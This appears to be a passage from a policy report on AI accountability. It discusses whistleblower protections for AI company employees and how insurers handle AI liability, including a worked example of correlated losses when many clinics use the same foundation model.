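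Whistleblowers are useful when people inside a company know about a problem that the company is concealing. Bommasani and colleagues recommended clear legal protection for them. California's SB 53 now protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks, and the AI Office has a confidential reporting tool, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Legal protection cannot guarantee someone another job in a small industry, so many employees will probably still stay silent. Those who do come forward can tell investigators what records to ask for, which outsiders often don't know.

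### Insurance

Insurance can provide money for the patient even if the vendor is too small to pay. Insurers can also require companies to run tests and keep logs before offering cover, and charge less to those that do. But they have little past data for setting prices. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so a business's ordinary liability policy may no longer cover these claims.

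Foundation models also create a risk that insurers find hard to spread. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, each with a 1% chance per year of a €100,000 claim. It expects to pay about €1 million a year. If the clinics' failures are independent, claims will exceed €2 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the clinics use the same model and one faulty update causes all the claims, the average is still €1 million a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying €100 million. It could reduce this risk by covering clinics that use different models, although many of those models may come from the same few developers.
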